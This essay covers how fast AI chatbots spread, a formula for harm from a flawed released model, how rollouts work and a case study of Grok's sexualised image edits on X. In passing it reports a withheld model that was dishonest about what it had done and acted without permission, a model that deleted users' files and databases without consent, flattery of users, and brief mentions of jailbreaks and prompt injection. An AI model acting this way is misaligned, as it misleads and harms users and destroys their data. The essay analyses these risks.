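# How fast AI is adopted, and how fast harm from a released model can spread

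## The stages between a model's release and the end of a harm

If hundreds of millions of people use an AI model with a flaw, how much harm does the flaw do before someone removes it? Most of these models are large language models, which companies train on very large collections of text, and often images, to answer questions, write, and operate other software. The best-known product of this kind is ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI. In November 2026 Adam Fry, who runs OpenAI's consumer products, said that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT at least once a week, as the Chinese outlet IT之家 reported in *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026). More than two million businesses also use OpenAI's models, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Hits 1 Billion Active Users, 2 Million Businesses* (2026).

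At that scale, a fault that only a tiny fraction of users encounter can still harm thousands of people in a week. The number of people harmed and the severity of the harm depend partly on the model and partly on how long its developer takes to notice and act.

### Versions, products and copies

Training sets the values of a model's many numerical parameters, or weights. A version is one fixed set of these weights. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, gives each version its own identifier and does not change the weights under that identifier. A flaw can still appear without a new version, because behaviour can shift slightly when Anthropic changes the systems around the weights, such as the classifiers that screen for unsafe content or the logic that picks each next word (*Model IDs and versioning*).

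Product names are even less precise. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI changed the style of GPT-5.5 Instant, both in ChatGPT and for business customers, but kept the name (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*, 2026). Someone who used it the day before the change and again the day after may have seen it behave differently.

The company that runs a chatbot decides which model answers its users. An API lets other companies' software send requests to a model that its developer or a cloud company runs. People using that software, which may be a bank's help desk or a programming tool, may not know whose model wrote the reply. API customers usually choose their model by name. OpenAI also offers them a label, "chat-latest", that points to the model ChatGPT currently uses; OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists updates to it in August, October and November. For production work, the company recommends its named models instead.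 Customers can also set their software to use one specific version of a model, which guards against surprise changes but can keep a flawed version in use after a corrected one is available.

ChatGPT and Claude run on hosted models, which the provider can change or switch off because it controls the servers. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, but reserves the right to move faster for safety or compliance reasons. After the shutdown date, the standard API no longer accepts requests for that model.

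An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run. Its developer can publish a corrected version but cannot switch off the copies people have already downloaded. *Beyond the binary*, by the think tank CFG, says that others can also train a downloaded model further to get around its built-in safeguards. The International AI Safety Report 2026 found that misuse of open-weight models is also harder to trace, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*.

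### From release to residual exposure

A flaw passes through six stages: release, first harmful output, recognition, the decision to act, removal, and residual exposure. Timing starts at release, and a flaw that the developer catches before then never reaches the public. *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (CBS News, 2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. Pearl's *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal account that the model was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done, and that it went ahead with tasks without asking permission.

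A model can produce its first harmful output very soon after release. If it handles a billion interactions a day and fails in one of every million, it fails every 86 seconds on average. These failures may go unnoticed. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divides the history of an AI harm into phases. In the earliest phase, nobody has yet observed an incident, but the paper warns that this may reflect poor detection and reporting rather than an absence of harm.

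Recognition is the moment when the provider accepts that the flaw exists, and the recognition time is the time from the flaw's release to that moment. Engineers who run large online services use a similar measure called time to detect, which Sachto (2022) defines in *Are your SLOs realistic?* as the time until a person learns of the problem. Recognition of an AI flaw may come much later than detection, since a provider can read complaints for days before it accepts that the model is flawed.

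*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of incidents in cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of the cases. The paper also notes that a provider's monitors may miss harm spread thinly over many people, so detection depends on reports from those affected. Providers also search for problems they have not yet identified. Where users' settings allow it, OpenAI has other models read past ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood worsened and judge whether something ChatGPT did was the cause. This kind of search can find a flaw only after it has reached users.

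The provider must then decide what to do, and it may hesitate even after accepting that a flaw exists. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), which proposes a framework for responding to dangerous models after release, names harm to the company itself and coordination problems as two of the obstacles. Shutdown is the most drastic option. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) lists milder ones: restricting particular users, limiting how often people can call the model, removing a capability or feature, and banning particular uses.

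Once the provider removes the flaw, it no longer affects users of the hosted model. The response time is the time between recognizing the flaw and removing it. A provider can often shorten it with a rollback, which replaces the flawed version with an earlier one. Sachto points out that in ordinary software, a rollback usually relieves users much faster than a repaired release would, even though the engineers have not yet found the cause.

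Residual exposure is use of the flawed version that continues after the fix, through software tied to that version or through copies. Some damage, such as the loss of a deleted file, can last after that use stops. This makes it hard to say when an incident ended. The European Commission's reporting form asks for a start date, an end date and a date of detection, but Sidhu and colleagues found that it formally defines none of them. "End date" could mean the day the developer fixed the system or the day the harm stopped.

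### The basic harm formula

The stages fit into a simple piece of accounting:

expected harm = interactions per day × failure rate × average harm per failure × days live

Days live is recognition time plus response time. The formula covers the hosted model only until removal, so any residual exposure must be added. Google Cloud's reliability engineers use a similar formula to rank the risks to an online service. In *Know thy enemy*, Brown adds the mean time to detect a fault to the mean time to repair it, then multiplies the sum by the expected number of faults per year and the share of users affected. This gives the expected loss of service per year. For an AI model that already has a flaw, the failure rate replaces the yearly frequency. The formula also needs a term for harm, because a wrong drug dose can do more harm than a wrong recipe.

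The provider knows one of the four factors, interactions per day, from its own logs, while outsiders get only occasional figures. ChatGPT's users sent about 2.5 billion prompts a day in mid-2025, up from about one billion in December 2024, according to TechRadar's *Google should be worried*. For a particular flaw, the relevant number is its exposure, the number of interactions in which it could appear, which may be far smaller than the total. For example, a fault in reading images can affect only the interactions that include images.

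The failure rate is the probability that one interaction produces a given bad output. When a flaw is rare, developers seldom know its failure rate at release. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, whereas released models process billions a day. A test of a thousand queries has about one chance in a thousand of exposing a failure that occurs once in a million queries.

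Average harm per failure, measured in money, injuries or another suitable unit, is usually the least certain factor, because the harm happens away from the provider's servers and a bad answer does no harm if the user ignores it. Databases of reported incidents give only a lower bound, as *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes.

The number of days a flaw was live is the easiest factor to establish afterwards, if someone knows when the flaw began. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to API customers on 22 September 2026, and on 25 September it fixed a bug that had made them worse at understanding images. It did not give the bug's start date in its changelog. If the bug was there from the first day, it was live for about three days.

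Take the invented model again, with a billion interactions a day and a failure rate of one in a million. It fails 1,000 times a day. If the flaw is live for five days, four of them before recognition and one after, the total is 5,000 failures. Changes to the inputs give these results:

| Change | Days live | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5,000 |
| Failure rate halved | 5 | 2,500 |
| Days live halved | 2.5 | 2,500 |
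| Recognition time halved, from 4 days to 2 | 3 | 3,000 |
| Response time halved, from 1 day to half a day | 4.5 | 4,500 |
| Only a tenth of traffic on the flawed version for the first two days | 5 | 3,200 |

Halving the days live has the same effect as halving the failure rate, because the formula multiplies them. But a developer can reduce the failure rate only by finding the flaw, or the type of flaw, in advance, whereas a fast response also works against flaws that nobody foresaw. In this example, most of the gain comes from recognizing the problem sooner, since a provider that takes four days to accept a problem gains little by fixing it in an afternoon. The last row assumes that recognition takes just as long under a gradual release, which may be optimistic because a tenth of the traffic also brings roughly a tenth of the complaints.

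Brown warns readers not to mistake a concrete number for a precise one, and recommends estimates that are likely to be within a factor of ten of the truth. Even that is ambitious for AI models, because if the estimates of the failure rate and the average harm could each be wrong by a factor of ten, their product could be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

### Three kinds of flaw

The formula works best for an accidental change in behaviour, where the model does something its developer did not intend and nobody has attacked it. The failure rate then depends on the model version and on what ordinary users ask of it, so it should stay fairly steady from day to day. OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made ChatGPT flatter its users, was a flaw of this kind, and so was the image bug. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an entry in the incident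 monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental body, describes a much more damaging case. GPT-5.6 Sol deleted users' files and whole operational databases without their consent. The entry dates from 12 July, three days after OpenAI released the model through its API.

Other flaws are weaknesses that do harm only when somebody exploits them. An attacker may word a request so that the model ignores its safeguards, or hide instructions in a web page that the model will read (prompt injection). The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), from a panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, cites tests in which sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time within ten attempts. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 7 percent. Real attackers learn from their failures and share what works, so there is no steady rate to put into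 the formula. Harm can also grow quickly from day to day. If use of an exploit doubles daily, the total harm is seven times the first day's after three days and 31 times after five, so a provider that stops it after three days instead of five prevents more than three quarters of the harm.

Some features work as built but enable abuse, such as an image generator that turns a photograph of a real person into a sexual picture on request. *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks* (Security Management, 2026) notes that deepfakes, which are realistic fabricated images or recordings, are among the growing concerns in the report's 2026 edition. In November 2026 OpenAI began to offer approved organisations a free classifier that helps them decide which images human reviewers should see first, with a separate signal for suspected AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Engineers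 have no bug to find in these cases, so recognition means accepting that the feature itself is the problem. Removal takes the feature away from people who used it harmlessly. The decision to act may well be the slowest stage for this kind of harm.

### Where the formula misleads

Total harm can rise without a model getting worse. In a case study of conversational AI and self-harm, the *pragmatic classification framework* estimates that incidents rose between two periods but use rose much faster, which would make the systems safer per use even as total harm grew. The formula also leaves out any harm the model prevented and what users lose when a provider withdraws it.

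Failures also cluster. Jones and colleagues measure a query's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the bad behaviour each time someone submits it. They found that much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. An overall failure rate of one in a million could mean that every query carries the same tiny risk, or that one query in a million fails every time. In the second case, the 5,000 failures would fall on people who asked much the same thing, perhaps because they have the same illness or use the same software. Clustered failures can do more damage to the group they hit, although they are easier to spot than scattered ones. Sidhu and colleagues list it as an open problem whether such a cluster counts as one incident or thousands.

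The largest difficulty is that the average harm per failure can hide rare, severe failures. Suppose each of the 5,000 failures costs a user one dollar, and the same flaw has a one-in-ten-billion chance per interaction of causing a ten-million-dollar loss. Over five days, the mild failures cost 5,000 dollars. The expected cost of the severe failure is five million dollars, a thousand times as much, but there is a 61 percent chance that it doesn't happen in that time and the provider's records contain only trivial complaints. Halving the number of days the model is live cuts the chance of at least one severe failure from 39 percent to 22 percent.

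## How fast chatbots have spread compared with earlier technologies

Interactions per day, the first factor in the harm formula, rise with the number of users. To show how fast chatbots gained users, news reports usually cite the fact that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in the two months after OpenAI launched it on 30 November 2022.

### Where the 100 million came from

Analysts at the Swiss bank UBS produced the number in a research note at the start of February 2023, and Reuters reported it in *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (Hu, 2023). UBS relied on Similarweb, a company that estimates website traffic. The bank estimated 123 million unique visitors a month and about 13 million a day, according to *ChatGPT May Be Fastest Growing App of All Time, UBS Says* (Wodecki, 2023). It had estimated 57 million for the end of December, according to ITIF's *OpenAI's ChatGPT User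 Base Has Grown Faster Than TikTok's or Instagram's* (2023).

The 100 million figure is therefore an outside company's estimate of visitors to a website. A person who opened the page once and left would count, and a person who used both a laptop and a phone might count twice. Wodecki also gives a Similarweb total of 266 million users since launch. That is far more than the December and January estimates combined, so unless those estimates were much too low, the total must count many people more than once.

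Two people who knew the actual figures gave the New York Times a much lower number, more than 30 million users and roughly five million visits a day two months after launch. The software developer Simon Willison quotes the article in *19th February 2023* (2023) and finds this number more reliable, because Similarweb works partly from data that browser extensions collect. OpenAI announced 100 million weekly users at its developer conference in November 2023, according to Willison (2025), *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog*. ChatGPT therefore reached 100 million users within its first year, but the estimate that it had that many after two months may be about three times too high.

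Hu's report compares ChatGPT with TikTok, which took about nine months after its global launch to reach 100 million users, and Instagram, which took two and a half years. Those times come from a different company, Sensor Tower, so the comparison mixes methods. Even on the lower figure of 30 million users in two months, ChatGPT grew faster, gaining an average of 15 million users a month, compared with 11 million for TikTok and about 3 million for Instagram.

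ChatGPT's record fell in July 2023, when Meta launched Threads, a rival to Twitter. Inquirer's *Meta's Twitter rival Threads surges to 100 million users faster than ChatGPT* reported that it passed 100 million sign-ups within five days. Sign-ups are a weaker measure than active use, and 9to5Mac's *Threads hits 100 million users in just 5 days* points out that people could join through their Instagram accounts, of which there were more than a billion. ChatGPT had no such head start. Threads may still be the more important precedent for anyone worried about flaws, because a company that already has a billion users can put a new product in front of 100 million of them in less than a week. Meta later built its chatbot, Meta AI, into Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and by May 2025 it reported a billion monthly users. Google reported 650 million monthly users for its Gemini app that October.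 Monthly counts run higher than weekly ones, so neither figure is directly comparable with OpenAI's.

### From 100 million to 1.2 billion

OpenAI now publishes weekly user counts. The table draws on 문 (2026), *출시 3년8개월만에…오픈AI, 활성이용자 10억명 달성*; TNW's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026); and Digital Watch's *ChatGPT reaches 800 million weekly users as OpenAI's value hits $500 billion*. The last row comes from OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026).

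| Date | Weekly users | Average growth per month since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 100 million | |
| August 2024 | 200 million | 11 million |
| February 2025 | 400 million | 33 million |
| August 2025 | 700 million | 50 million |
| October 2025 | 800 million | 50 million |
| February 2026 | 900 million | 25 million |
| July 2026 | 1 billion | 20 million |
| September 2026 | 1.2 billion | 100 million |

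OpenAI had hoped to reach a billion users by the end of 2025, but it took seven months longer. TNW attributes part of the delay to competition from Gemini and from cheaper Chinese models. The billion covers all of OpenAI's products, including its programming tool Codex, as CTV News noted, so ChatGPT alone may have had slightly fewer users.

Facebook took eight and a half years to reach a billion users, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. CTV News gives six years, which cannot be right, since Facebook opened in February 2004 and announced its billion in October 2012. Facebook's figure counted monthly rather than weekly users. ChatGPT reached a billion monthly users in June 2026, about three years and seven months after launch.

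Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* describes the method that OpenAI's researchers set out in 2025, which counts logged-in users by their login details and logged-out users by their browser cookies. Someone who has two accounts, or who clears their cookies and comes back, is counted twice. It is unclear when OpenAI began to include logged-out visitors in the numbers it announces, or whether it still counts in the same way. This uncertainty matters most for the last row of the table. On 8 September OpenAI still gave the figure as "more than one billion", and three weeks later it gave 1.2 billion. The true number may have been well above a billion for some time, or OpenAI may have changed how it counts.

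### The S-shaped curve

Economists and marketing researchers usually describe the spread of a new product with an S-shaped curve. Adoption starts slowly because few people know of the product, speeds up as users show it to others, and slows again as fewer potential users remain.

In 1969 Frank Bass, an American marketing scholar, gave the curve its best-known mathematical form:

new adopters in a period = (p + q × F) × (M − N)

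M is the number of people who will eventually adopt the product, N is the number who already have, and F is N divided by M. The coefficient of innovation, p, is the chance that someone who has not yet adopted does so in a given period without influence from existing users, perhaps after seeing an advertisement. The coefficient of imitation, q, measures how much the chance of adopting rises as others adopt. At launch F is zero, so only p matters. When q is much larger than p, adoption is fastest shortly before half of the eventual adopters have joined.

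If p is 0.03 and q is 0.38 per year, a third of the eventual adopters have the product after five years and about 81 percent after ten. Doubling p raises the five-year share to 52 percent, while doubling q instead raises it to 66 percent. ChatGPT probably had an unusually high p because it was free, ran in a web browser, and worked on equipment its first users already owned.

The weekly counts fit this curve well until the summer of 2026. Growth peaked at about 50 million users a month in 2025 and then fell by more than half. In July, a forecaster might have taken 600 million, the middle of the steepest stretch, as the halfway point and predicted a ceiling of about 1.2 billion. Two months later OpenAI announced that it had reached that number, and growth was apparently the fastest yet. Estimates of M are notoriously poor before a curve has flattened. The model also doesn't suit weekly users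 well, because Bass counted each adopter once and did not subtract people who stopped.

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, though the delay was shorter for newer technologies. Comin and Hobijn counted from the invention, while people who describe ChatGPT's spread count from the launch of a finished product. The equivalent starting point for chatbots would be 2017 at the latest, when Google researchers published the design behind today's language models, and could be decades earlier.

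*After the ChatGPT Moment*, by the research group Epoch AI, uses data on American households to fit a trend in how long technologies took to spread. Electricity took about four decades to reach 70 percent of households, and the telephone took about six. According to the trend, the time to reach 70 percent fell from around 40 years for a technology introduced in 1900 to around 17 years for one introduced in 2000. Extended to 2022, the trend predicts that a new technology would take about eight years to reach 10 percent of its market and ten and a half to reach 30 percent.

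Epoch estimates that 10 percent of Americans used ChatGPT every week just under two years after its launch, and 30 percent about six months later. The 30 percent date looks a few months early. Epoch calculates American users by multiplying OpenAI's worldwide count by the American share of visits to the website, which it puts at 15.7 percent. Reaching 30 percent of Americans would therefore require about 650 million weekly users worldwide, and OpenAI did not report 700 million until August 2025. Even with that correction, ChatGPT reached 30 percent in under three years, while the trend for earlier technologies predicts more than ten. Epoch acknowledges that it is comparing individuals with households, and that it fitted the trend only to technologies that eventually reached 70 percent. Some earlier technologies, such as refrigerators, also cost much more than a free ChatGPT account.

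### Surveys of American users

User counts don't show how many people use any AI system at all. The best-known attempt to measure this is *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026), which reports a series of nationally representative surveys of Americans aged 18 to 64. The surveys covered the use of generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content, at work and at home. In late 2024, 45 percent of respondents used it, and 27 percent of employed respondents had used it for work in the previous week.

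To compare these results with older technologies, the economists counted from the first mass-market version of each. They used ChatGPT for generative AI, the IBM PC of 1981 for the personal computer (PC), and the opening of the network to commercial traffic in 1995 for the internet. Measured this way, generative AI spread faster than either. These starting points are defensible, but earlier ones are possible. Hobbyists were buying home computers in the 1970s, and programmers could use OpenAI's earlier GPT-3 model in 2020. Epoch found that starting from GPT-3 adds about two years, which still leaves AI ahead of the historical trend.

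The published article makes a stronger claim than the working paper of the same name, although both describe late 2024:

| | Working paper | Published article |
|---|---|---|
| Americans aged 18–64 who use generative AI | nearly 40% | 45% |
| Workers who used it for work in the previous week | 23% | 27% |
| Workers who used it every workday | 9% | 10% |
| Share of work hours in which people used it | 1–5% | 1–7% |
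| Time saved, as a share of all work hours | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Speed of adoption at work | as fast as the PC | faster than the PC |

The higher figures cover the same period, so they do not reflect another year of growth. The result for work is fragile, because a revision of four percentage points changed it from a tie with the PC to a lead. The lead in overall use, at home and work combined, is wider and holds in every version.

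### Why surveys and telemetry disagree

More recent estimates are higher. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* estimates that 62 percent of American adults used generative AI in May 2026. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) gives about half that share for the first quarter of the year, 31.3 percent of Americans aged 15 to 64. Its worldwide estimate for the same age group is 17.8 percent.

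Microsoft estimates adoption from telemetry, the anonymised usage data that its software sends back from people's devices, rather than from a survey. It counts the people who used a generative AI product during the period, then adjusts for differences between countries in population, internet access, and the operating systems and devices people use. The telemetry may miss people who use chatbots only on an iPhone, so Microsoft has to estimate their number through this adjustment.

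Only a small part of the gap can come from surveys counting people who tried a chatbot once and gave up. Nearly 90 percent of the users in the Stanford data say they use these tools every week, which comes to about 56 percent of adults, still far above 31 percent. Survey respondents may overstate their use, and people who answer surveys may be keener on technology than people who don't.

OpenAI's user counts offer a rough check on these estimates. Microsoft's 17.8 percent of the world's roughly 5.3 billion people aged 15 to 64 is about 940 million. ChatGPT alone had 900 million weekly users in February 2026, and Microsoft's figure is meant to include Gemini, Meta AI and the Chinese chatbots too. Either Microsoft's estimate is too low or OpenAI's count is inflated by duplicates, and quite possibly both. If the US share of ChatGPT visits is still the 15.7 percent that Epoch reported for 2025,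 the United States would have about 140 million weekly users, or roughly 40 percent of its population, which falls between the survey and telemetry estimates.

Microsoft's numbers may be more useful for comparing places than for measuring total use. Use was 70.1 percent in the United Arab Emirates and averaged 15.4 percent across the Global South, which was falling further behind richer countries. In South Korea, use rose by about five percentage points in the second half of 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5, which handled Korean much better than earlier models. Adoption can appear to stall in a country and then rise quickly once the technology works in the local language.

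### Is this unusually fast?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt that such comparisons prove much. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity and computers did. They accept that more people adopted generative AI in two years than adopted the PC in three. But a PC was expensive (IBM's first cost more than 1,500 dollars) and a chatbot is free to try, so trying a chatbot is weaker evidence of how much a person values it. They also note that most people used AI infrequently. An early version of the survey by Bick and colleagues found that AI use accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours.

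Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to keep spreading slowly wherever mistakes have serious consequences. They reviewed about 50 cases of institutions using software to predict how individuals will behave or fare, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. They attribute this largely to safety, because nobody can test a complex model in every situation in which it will be used. They cite a tool from the medical software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Regulators slow adoption further.

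The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, quotes and answers these passages in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It argues that Narayanan and Kapoor looked only at the most cautious institutions, whereas the boldest adopters set the pace. A hospital needed meetings, contracts and training before it could install a sepsis predictor, but a doctor can just open ChatGPT, and the group cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors had used it for clinical decisions. It adds that hours of use are a poor measure of importance, since an official could get the outline of a tariff policy from a chatbot in one sitting. The adopters that matter most to its forecasts are AI companies, governments and armed forces, and it sees little to slow adoption by AI companies.

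Later evidence partly supports each side. Narayanan and Kapoor were largely right about how intensively ordinary people use AI. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, only about a quarter of Americans who use generative AI use it every day, or roughly 15 percent of adults. Surveys disagree about whether adoption at work is still rising. Those by Gallup and by Bick and colleagues show it rising towards 50 percent, while one by the economist Jonathan Hartley and colleagues shows it falling. Senior executives surveyed between May and July 2026 did not expect a rapid increase. On balance, 4 percent of firms expected to go from using no AI to using some within three years.

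Use per person is rising. *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026), an article by OpenAI's finance chief, reports that people on individual plans sent about 50 percent more messages a day six months after signing up than in their first month. The share of ChatGPT users with a paid subscription has also grown, from 4 percent in April 2025 (about 20 million of 500 million, by Epoch's figures) to about 8 percent in December 2026 (more than 100 million of 1.2 billion, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*). Part of that increase may come from counting business accounts, but it still somewhat weakens the objection that chatbots are popular only because they are free.

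The dispute over consequential work is harder to settle because the two sides count different things. Narayanan and Kapoor count systems that an institution has formally installed. The AI Futures Project counts professionals who consult a chatbot on their own initiative, and the 76 percent figure doesn't measure how often they do so or whether they follow the advice. Both descriptions can be true of the same hospital. The second kind of use is more troubling for the spread of a flaw, because the hospital has never tested the model its doctors use and may not know which one it is.

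### Growth that user counts miss

ChatGPT's weekly user count does not necessarily include people who use OpenAI's models through other companies' software. OpenAI measures its API traffic in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. The API handled about 200 million tokens a minute in November 2023, according to Willison's live blog, and six billion by October 2025, according to OpenAI (2025). *Accelerating the next phase of AI*, also from OpenAI, reports more than 15 billion by the first half of 2026. Between November 2023 and October 2025, weekly ChatGPT users grew eightfold and API traffic grew thirtyfold.

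The number of requests may have grown less than thirtyfold, because newer models often write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which uses many more tokens for the same question. Agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, use even more. Sina's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026) reports that 35 million people a week were using OpenAI's agent products by September 2026.

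The number of business customers is a steadier measure. OpenAI reported more than two million at the end of July 2026 and 2.5 million in early September. But a bank that runs its help desk on an OpenAI model counts as one business, however many people write to the help desk.

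## How quickly a new version or feature reaches existing users

ChatGPT took three years and eight months after its launch to reach a billion weekly users, but OpenAI can give all of them a different model in a day or two. A technology spreads gradually as people decide to start using it, but existing users of a hosted model get an update automatically with their next message. They install nothing and may not notice the change. In April 2025, OpenAI took two days to roll out the GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT flatter its users.

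A new feature can appear just as quickly, since the provider can add a button to every user's screen overnight. But the feature does harm only when people use it, so exposure also depends on how many people want it.

### How a rollout works

Large software companies rarely move all their users to a new version at once. They often start with an A/B test, giving the new version to a small, randomly chosen share of users while everyone else keeps the old one. The company then compares the two groups, for example on how often people rate an answer well, return the next day or run into an error. It learns only about what it measures, so a version with a flaw that many people enjoy, such as flattery, can win the test.

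If the results look good, the company raises the share of accounts that get the new version in steps, a process called a percentage ramp. A common method uses each account's identifier to assign it a number from 0 to 99. At 1 percent, only accounts numbered 0 get the new version, and at 10 percent, accounts numbered 0 to 9 do, so people who already have it keep it. The company moves to the next step by changing one setting.

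Finally, the company makes the new version the default, which most people never change. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT, with software that sends harder questions to a reasoning model, which is slower and reasons at length before it answers. Three days later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1 percent to 7 percent, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7 to 24 percent. Those subscribers could have picked a reasoning model from the menu before, but most had not.

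A ramp concentrates exposure after its last step. Take the invented model from the harm formula, with a billion interactions a day and one failure in a million, and suppose its provider releases it to 1, 10 and 100 percent of users on successive days:

| Day | Share of users | Interactions with the new version | Expected failures | Share of three-day total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10 million | 10 | 1% |
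| 2 | 10% | 100 million | 100 | 9% |
| 3 | 100% | 1 billion | 1,000 | 90% |

The first three hours of the third day bring more exposure than the previous two days combined. A provider that stops at the end of the second day avoids most of the harm, but it would have to act on about 110 failures in 110 million interactions. This is one reason a limited release is a weak test for rare flaws. Waiting longer before the last step adds fairly little harm, since a week at 10 percent produces 700 failures, fewer than one day at full release.

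### New features in products people already have

A company can also add AI to a product people already use for other reasons. Google puts AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above many of its search results. In July 2025 its parent company, Alphabet, reported that AI Overviews had more than two billion monthly users, fourteen months after Google introduced them in the United States. Because those users did not have to choose a chatbot or open an account, the count is poor evidence that people want the summaries, but it does indicate how many people an error in them could reach.

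Meta used the same route for Meta AI. Features delivered through operating system updates reach users a little more slowly, because each device's owner has to install the update. In January 2025, Apple began turning on Apple Intelligence automatically when people updated a compatible iPhone.

### Grok's image editing on X

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owned the social network X when this case began. X users can call on Grok in a public thread, and it answers in the same thread (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, 2026). Grok had 83.5 million monthly users in the last quarter of 2025, by one outside estimate. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) contrasts that number with a safety team that reportedly had two or three members for most of the year.

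In late December 2025 Musk announced that X users could have Grok edit images on the site with one click. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, reports in *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) that use rose sharply on 29 December. The New York Times reporters Conger, Freedman and Thompson, in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026), date the surge to 31 December, when Musk posted a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. They found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from then until 8 January, against 311,762 in the nine days before. The two dates are compatible, since the Center counted 4.6 million images from 29 December, so perhaps 200,000 date from the two days before Musk's picture.

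Image output rose fourteenfold. X's head of product reported record engagement on 6 January, but X cannot have gained users at anything like that rate, so most of the increase must have come from existing users requesting far more images. A percentage ramp, which gives a feature to a growing share of users, would have given limited protection against such demand. If X had offered the feature to only a tenth of its users, a fourteenfold rise among them would still have produced more images than all users together had made before.

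Demand for fake intimate images quickly led to harm because the feature removed most of the work of making and spreading them. Fontana and colleagues list four steps that a person once had to take: finding a capable tool, obtaining a photograph, generating the picture in private, and publishing it somewhere else. On X, the photograph is often already there and Grok's reply is public, so a single request can replace all four steps. For comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake images of real people, hosted 43,000 sexual videos at its peak in 2023, according to Conger and colleagues.

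### How many images were sexualised

The newspaper and the nonprofit published their estimates on the same day, 22 January 2026, and the totals differ by more than a million:

| | Conger and colleagues | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 31 December to 8 January | 29 December to 8 January |
| All images by Grok in that period | more than 4.4 million | 4.6 million |
| Images examined | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | random sample of 20,000 |
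| What counted | sexualised images of women | photorealistic sexualised images of anyone |
| Share of images | at least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | at least 1.8 million | about 3 million |
| Of which appear to show children | no estimate | about 23,000 |

Both used AI to classify the images. The reporters used one model to find pictures of women and another to judge whether these were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. The Center used a single tool with an F1 score of 95 percent. The F1 score combines how many of the sexualised images a tool catches with how often it is right when it labels an image sexualised.

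Chance accounts for very little of the gap, since a random sample of 20,000 images has a margin of error of less than one percentage point. The definitions matter more, because the Center included men and counted anyone in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing. An earlier analysis, Bouchaud's *Grok Unleashed*, supports this explanation. It found that 53 percent of 20,000 Grok images from 25 December to 1 January contained people in minimal attire, of whom 81 percent appeared to be women. Women in minimal attire therefore appeared in roughly 43 percent of all the images, close to the newspaper's figure.

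The estimate for children is less precise because it rests on only 101 images in the sample. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. The true number could be even higher, since reviewers included only people who were clearly under 18. Vergnolle's claim of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material goes further than the evidence, because 23,000 is the middle of the range and the estimate counts swimwear pictures that may not be illegal.

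Neither estimate measures consent. The Center's researchers did not have the users' requests or the original photographs, so they could not tell whether a picture altered a photograph of a real person, whether that person had agreed, or whether the original was already sexualised. The requests are better evidence of what users intended. For *Grok'd*, the research group CIR collected 1,625 requests for abusive images from a single hour on 7 January. Women were the subject of 72 percent, and nearly all of those requests were sexual. More than half of the 1,625 requests used similar or repeated wording, which X could have blocked fairly easily. Because CIR found the requests by searching for keywords, they cannot show what share of Grok's users wanted such images.

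### What the restrictions left open

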